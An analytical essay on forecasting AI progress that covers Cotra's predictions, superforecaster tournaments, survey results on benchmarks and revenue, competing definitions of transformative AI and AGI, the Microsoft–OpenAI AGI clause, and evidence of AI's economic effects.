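In January Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's best expert in every field. She didn't think the early milestones should automatically raise those probabilities. One reason was that she had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI.

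A fair forecasting question needs a task that a stranger could judge, and this requirement probably favours tasks that AI learns early. If a judge can recognise success from a written description, a developer can often write a program that recognises it too, and then train a model on thousands of graded attempts. A full description, like those in programming contests, also means the system doesn't have to work out what a client wants.

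In a follow-up post a few weeks after her predictions, Cotra cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. She thought agents could already do over 100 hours of human work on extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler. Both figures are for programming, so the subject alone can't explain the gap. The comparison is rough, because METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours and the web has a lot of code for C compilers.

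The results in her five fields fit the same pattern, since software can check a proof but not a wedding. But AI companies also put far more effort into mathematics, and a wedding, unlike a proof, depends on florists and other people responding. Five fields are too few to tell how much each of these differences matters.

She also knew in January which tasks she had chosen, so their being easy to specify can't fully explain why AI did them sooner than she forecast. If she had allowed correctly for how easy they were to specify, AI would have done them earlier than other work but no earlier than she predicted. She must have underestimated either AI's general progress or how much a precise description helps. Only faster general progress than she expected would be a strong reason to expect automated research sooner.

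### Whether a proof counts as a paper

Cotra's harder mathematics task was to write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish. By August, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. When she announced that her prediction had failed, several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper.

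She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she judged the task done in spirit, but conceded that AI's poor writing might keep it from being strictly done by the end of the year. The ambiguity became more obvious three months later with the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem is important enough for any journal, but nobody has a version of the proof that a referee could read.

Whether the paper counts makes a large difference to her score. Suppose that by the end of the year AI has done four of the 80% tasks and none of the four 20% tasks besides the paper. Her average Brier penalty is 0.10 if the paper doesn't count and 0.16 if it does, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time. She gets the worse score when the results match her probabilities exactly, with four of the easier tasks done and one of the harder ones.

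### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a larger set of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

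| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters' forecasts put the chance of all four results at about 1 in 32,000 if the results were independent, and at 2.3%, the chance of the least likely one, if one general improvement in language models would bring all four. The results were closely related, so the second figure is probably nearer the truth. The four misses are therefore largely one mistake about how fast language models would improve, made in a tournament that ended the month before ChatGPT came out.

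Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier contest, held from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters made the same mistake. Both they and AI experts underestimated scores on benchmarks such as MATH. The AI experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters continued to guess too low.

Across all 38 tournament questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In these examples, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate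 on climate technology.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and those rules do well on both. Someone could therefore earn a good score by expecting little to happen, without any insight into AI.

That makes it less surprising that accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks, including human extinction. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction, so everyone else can't simply defer to them.

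This is weak evidence that no link exists, because scores from 38 questions contain a lot of luck. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. A good forecast of hydrogen prices also has no obvious bearing on whether advanced AI would be dangerous. But for now, nobody can use the tournament to argue that better forecasters are either more or less worried.

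### Revenue grew faster than forecasters expected

A survey of forecasts for 2025 offers some evidence against the common view that AI improves at tests as fast as optimists expect but becomes useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Sage, the group behind the website AI Digest, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Half of its 421 respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually bullish about AI.

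Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results. The second column shows the latest figure listed in the survey when it opened.

| Measure | Starting figure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = expert solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
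| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, though the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 percentage points too low and those made afterwards were about 10 points too high, but these errors nearly cancelled out in the combined median.

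Revenue was almost double the median forecast. The question was about annualised revenue, meaning December's revenue multiplied by 12. Cotra, who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion, and by her account the result was about $30.5 billion. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which was close to $17 billion. She then realised she had probably just multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, so misreading the question wouldn't have changed her forecast.

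The starting figure was out of date. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reproduces what respondents saw, including an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch puts the three companies' true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Cotra multiplied a starting figure of roughly $4.5 billion by 3.8. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, which she would reasonably have called only somewhat too low. The same correction raises the median respondent's forecast to about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of that forecast's error.

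The rest of the error came from underestimating how fast revenue would grow. The survey said that its revenue figure was from August, and it also quoted OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which implied an even higher annualised figure by December. A median forecast of $16 billion for three companies left little revenue for the other two. Respondents were also overconfident. Only 58% of those who gave an 80% confidence range had the true revenue inside it, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

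A separate group of nine forecasters made a similar mistake on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). In February 2025, their median forecast was $18.2 billion and their 75th percentile was $26.2 billion.

Of the survey's two everyday measures, revenue came in far above the forecast and public concern well below it, so it isn't true that tests always exceed forecasts while everyday outcomes always fall short. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness. Companies may pay for AI tools that don't yet help them much, and the total would rise if customers switched from Google, which the survey left out because its AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest. But customers had clearly found more reasons to pay than even these bullish forecasters expected.

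The accurate benchmark forecasts are less useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that a naive reading of the results puts human-level AI on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents who expected it later did just as well in the survey, so the same reasoning would support their dates too. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

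### How much a short list can show

Cotra's record shows the risk of learning too much from one list of predictions. In 2025 she expected too much progress on almost every benchmark, but in 2026 she expected too little on most of her tasks. Using her 2025 errors to correct her 2026 predictions would have made them worse.

Even a perfect result on five predictions is weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five tasks an 80% chance of being done by AI by the end of the year, and AI does all five. If 80% was the right probability and the tasks were independent, this would happen 33% of the time. If she was far too cautious and the right probability was 95%, it would happen 77% of the time. Five successes would therefore multiply the odds that she was too cautious by only 2.4, and by less if the tasks tend to succeed together.

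The grouping of predictions can also change the score. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored the organisation's own detailed scenario of fast AI progress. Weighting each category equally put progress at about 58–66% of the predicted pace. Weighting each prediction equally gave higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

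Short lists of predictions are much better at exposing a large error than at measuring the pace of progress. If a group gives an event a 2.3% chance and it happens, even that one event should probably make the group rethink how it forecasts AI. But a list of ten tasks can't show whether AI is moving 30% or 50% faster than expected, particularly when the forecaster chose the tasks and judges the results.

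Forecasters could reduce the bias towards easily specified tasks by drawing tasks at random from records of what people do at work, then paying people in those jobs to judge whether the AI did them well. This would cost more than looking up a score, and the judges would sometimes disagree. Many of the tasks would also be hard to describe precisely, but leaving them out would bring back the bias.

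## Transformative AI defined by ability and by economic effect

"Transformative AI" can be defined by capability, meaning what systems can do when tested, or by economic impact, meaning measured effects on output, growth or employment. Forecasters have to choose between these definitions because even if AI could do every task in a random sample of people's work, employers might keep paying people to do that work.

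### What the definitions require

The best-known definition dates from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as significant as "the agricultural or industrial revolution".

Open Philanthropy's definition requires a much larger change than it seems to. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most newcomers misunderstand it, partly because people usually use "fourth industrial revolution" to mean something far smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

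It is also hard to tell when AI has reached that threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause a change on that scale. The industrial revolution took generations, and someone living in Manchester in 1790 could not have dated its arrival.

Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits any one of three descriptions:

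- It could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do, without help and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of its wages.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The description based on jobs is a capability definition, because AI could meet it even if nobody used it. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither version strictly implies the other. He deliberately kept the term broad to include an AI that sped up science enormously but couldn't do most jobs.

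Others have replaced the historical comparison with a number a judge can check. A survey that followed the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament counted AI as transformative if world output in some year exceeded 115% of the highest total in any previous full year. A 2021 report from Open Philanthropy defines "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year. At 3% growth, roughly the recent rate, world output doubles in about 23 years. At 15% it doubles in five years, and at 30% in under three.

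Comparing output with the best earlier year rules out recoveries from a slump. If a disaster cut world output by 15% and output then grew by 17%, it would still be slightly below its old peak.

Capability definitions differ mainly in how much AI must be able to do. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An older survey used the same name for machines that can do *most* jobs as well as a typical person, so two forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence" may have quite different targets.

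### From a capable system to a changed economy

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often conflate. "Capability existence" is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. "Operational deployment" is when widely used products or workflows include that ability. "Societal transformation onset" is when AI begins to have a measurable, large-scale effect on areas such as productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, and economists usually forecast transformation. A computer scientist's forecast of AGI by 2030 and an economist's forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

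Each stage can be delayed for its own reasons. The capability may need new methods, or more good training text than people have written. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models may use up the public supply between 2026 and 2032. Even when a system has the capability, laboratory tests may not be able to show it. A company might then hold the system back for legal or strategic reasons, and customers might worry about who is liable for its mistakes. Customers who buy it still have to reorganise their work around it, and some changes also require robots, factories or the consent of people whose jobs are at risk.

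The usual precedent is electricity. American manufacturers adopted it an estimated two to four decades before it raised productivity across their industry. The gains depended on rebuilding factories around electric motors, which took much longer than buying them.

AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because it is software. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But sign-ups are a poor guide to the last stage, when organisations such as hospitals change how they work, because that takes years. A better argument for speed is that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganising itself. This argument can't be tested on past technologies such as the electric motor, because they had no such ability.

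### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most quoted evidence on how much wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked 1,714 respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another 774 about the "full automation of labor", when "all occupations are fully automatable", and the 50% date was 2116.

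Grace and colleagues calculated both years from respondents' answers, with each person giving three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so neither year is the typical respondent's own date.

They also varied the form of the question at random. Half the respondents gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and half gave a probability for each of several fixed dates, such as 20 years away. For machines that do every task, the first group's forecast reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34. The form of the question alone therefore doubled the forecast time, and the 2047 figure combines the two forecasts.

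The survey's instructions for both tasks and occupations were to "think feasibility, not adoption", so both questions, as written, are about capability. If machines can do every task better than people, they should also be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Despite the instructions, Sarma and colleagues read this gap partly as the time the economy will take to absorb AI, since they describe the 2116 date as one that requires deployment as well as capability.

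Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it, but they offer several possibilities. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which probably led them to give later dates. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought more about physical work when they pictured whole occupations, or forecast adoption despite being told to forecast feasibility.

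Some of the gap could therefore reflect a delay that respondents expect, but only if many of them ignored the instruction. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years, so the gap isn't a fluke. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to ask about tasks after the same warm-up questions about jobs. Until someone does, the 69-year gap is much better evidence that wording affects people's answers than that AI will take that long to spread.

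The dates themselves are not very reliable. The same researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them, in three years. When asked which jobs AI would automate last, they named computer and mathematical occupations more often than any other kind.

The team ran a newer survey in 2024, but its results don't seem to be public. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the series, from October 2025, describes them as "coming soon".

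### Same threshold, different label

Hadshar reports another set of answers from the 2022 tournament to differently worded questions. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The others in this table come from the survey the institute gave participants afterwards.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
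| AGI by 2070: cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% | 25% |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070: world output above 115% of any earlier year | 3.8% | 16% |
| World output above 115% of any earlier year by 2100 | 3% | 10% |

The last two rows are about the same event, and the later deadline should make it more likely, but both groups gave the later deadline a lower probability. The obvious difference is that one question called the event "transformative AI" and the other asked only about growth. The label seems to have reminded people of a way such growth could happen, or led them to forecast something other than the threshold in the definition.

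The superforecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on tests, so their probabilities may all be too low. Comparing the rows is still useful because the same people answered both growth questions.

Opinions and definitions have both shifted since then. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel answered questions in April and May about a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A footnote to the same article instead describes the target as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

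The headline medians were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on the system arriving this century, which the median panellist in each group considered 80% likely. The experts' overall probability of AGI therefore reaches 50% when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Their conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% around 2057.

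The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so each panellist was predicting their colleagues' opinion rather than the arrival of AGI. That avoids an argument over tests, but the date could move if the panel's membership changed or its members raised their standards.

The experts also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On average, they gave a 24% chance that it will rank with agriculture as a "technology of the millennium" and an 11% chance that it will rank higher still. That makes a 35% chance of something close to Karnofsky's original definition, but their other answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians. Still, many of the experts seem to think that AI could transform the world before it can do every office job, a possibility Karnofsky allowed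 for. Sarma and colleagues' stages may therefore be a poor guide to the order of events if "capability" means general ability.

### How much growth would AGI bring?

The argument for explosive growth starts from history. For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up. In the late 19th century, families in rich countries began having fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer produced extra workers. If AI can replace human labour, extra output can pay for more machines that do work and produce ideas, and the feedback loop starts again.

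The main objection is that the loop requires nearly everything to be automated. Suppose machines do 70% of the work behind every product at no cost, while people still do the other 30%. The same number of people could then produce at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times as much. Spread over 20 years, that increase is about 6.2% a year, well below a 15% threshold. The limit disappears only if machines can do the remaining 30% too, so growth depends heavily on whether they can do every task or only most tasks.

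Metaculus forecasters fall somewhere between these views. In the latest reading, their median forecast for the world's average annual growth five years after AGI was 7.4%. Only 35 people had answered, compared with about 1,900 on the general question. The median was 9.3% in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual* in October 2024, and 9.4% the following June. The 75th percentile has moved much more, from 23% in June 2025 to 11.6% in the latest reading, although only three more people had joined. With so few forecasters, a handful of people changing their minds could easily cause that drop.

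Other questions on the site sound far more dramatic. In 2024, 165 forecasters on Barnett's *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* gave a 57% chance that world GDP would grow by at least 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI. On Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), 63 forecasters expected world output to exceed that of every earlier year by 25% about four years after AGI.

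These forecasts could be consistent. Four years of 4% growth followed by one year of 25% growth average 7.9% a year, close to the smaller question's median. But a journalist could accurately report either that forecasters expect 7% growth after AGI or that they expect 30%, and the two reports would give readers very different impressions.

Economists expect much less. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups about a "rapid" scenario for 2030. In that scenario, AI can do years of research in days or months and write prize-worthy books, and robots can help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as people. The economists forecast US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 in this scenario, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with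 AI responsible for about half of the drop.

An AI that could do all this would meet most capability-based definitions of transformative AI. But if the economists are right, it would never bring growth close to a 15% threshold, so a question about economic impact would resolve No.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. The tournament survey offers similar evidence. If fast growth requires AGI, the superforecasters' answers imply a 29% chance of fast growth by 2070 given AGI by then (3.8/13), and the experts' answers imply 64% (16/25). The experts gave about twice the superforecasters' probability of AGI and about twice their probability of fast growth given AGI, so even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would have settled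 only about half of their disagreement about growth.

### A definition with money attached

For several years, a large amount of money depended on what counted as AGI, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI's 2018 charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies.

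The charter's definition was too vague for so much to depend on it, because it doesn't specify which work counts or who decides. OpenAI had a reason to conclude early that AGI had been achieved, while Microsoft had a reason never to accept that conclusion.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had used a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test was stated in dollars, but it defined AGI by ability rather than economic impact, since the systems didn't have to have earned the profits yet. One company would therefore have had to forecast the profits and persuade the other to believe the forecast.

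Profit is also a strange proxy for intelligence. A fairly ordinary chatbot could earn $100 billion from advertising over enough years, while a brilliant system might earn very little if five competitors with equally good systems pushed the price down. Since $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, a system could also pass this test without causing anything like an industrial revolution.

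In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself. In February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

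Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying the payments to AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force, which seems right, although the announcement doesn't mention AGI.

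OpenAI's president said in September that he thought AGI had arrived, but by then this was only an opinion. Six months earlier, a formal declaration that it had arrived would have sent the question to the panel, with OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at stake. Both companies had good lawyers and access to the technology, and they chose fixed dates after trying a capability test, a profit test and a panel.

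### What the economy shows so far

In late 2026 AI was clearly affecting the US economy, but mostly through what companies spent on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the economy with and without the data-centre boom. Furman estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the US imports most of the equipment, and that the accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6%. The estimate left out any productivity gains from using AI, and Furman described the signs of them as "debatable and not large".

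A judge who looked only at GDP could misread these figures. Building data centres would have raised output even if the AI inside them had been useless. If share prices crashed next year, AI's measured contribution would shrink even if the models had improved.

Productivity, or output per hour of work, should be a better measure, but its causes are hard to separate. US productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, according to Furman's figures in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026). Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total over that period. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, attributes the recent improvement mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. It also reports that most firms use AI little or not at all. Feng also interviewed the economist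 Ilian Mihov, who sees no AI miracle and calculates that American firms in 2026 were getting slightly less output from the same workers and equipment.

Similarly, 37% of companies in McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, reported that AI had affected their operating profit, a share no higher than before.

A small change in average productivity can hide large changes within firms. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI, while others have barely started or are paying people to experiment with it and have no results yet. Suppose the successful 10% became 20% more productive, while another 20% of firms lost 10% of their productivity to experiments. If the firms were the same size, the average change would be zero. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for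 weak figures, but anyone can offer it for as long as the figures stay weak. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley talk about.

Furman published his estimate of AI's effect on GDP on 9 November. Eleven days later, it was announced that AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That month was one of the most important in the history of AI under a capability definition, even though hardly anything had happened under an economic-impact definition.

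### Which definition for which decision

The best argument for economic measures is that AI's abilities may never be put to use. Researchers once predicted that AI would make radiologists unnecessary, and it can now read many kinds of scan. But Mihov points out that hospitals want more radiologists than before, because a doctor with AI can read far more images. The same gap exists on a larger scale in programming, where AI has increased the amount of code written much more than the number of releases. A doubling of world output is also much harder to fake than a high test score, which a model can be trained to get.

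Timing is the biggest weakness of those measures. A government that waited for 15% growth before preparing for dangerous AI would start years too late. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety rules should respond to what systems can do, because a dangerous ability can cause harm before many people use it, while policies on jobs and training can wait for effects in the labour market. That seems right for safety, but waiting is riskier for jobs, since retraining takes years and the change happens quickly in some of the forecasts above. On one Metaculus question, 28 forecasters expected only about 40% of Americans to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% now.

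A question about economic growth can also resolve No even though AI has transformed the world. For example, if autonomous weapons started a world war, AI would meet Karnofsky's definition while world output fell.

A forecasting platform could ask about ability and effect separately. For example, it could ask when AI will meet the panel's 90th-percentile definition and, if it does, what US productivity growth will average over the following five years. These questions would distinguish someone who expects AGI in 2030 and 3% growth from someone who expects AGI in 2030 and 30% growth. The growth question would take longer to score, but most of the experts' disagreement seems to be about growth.
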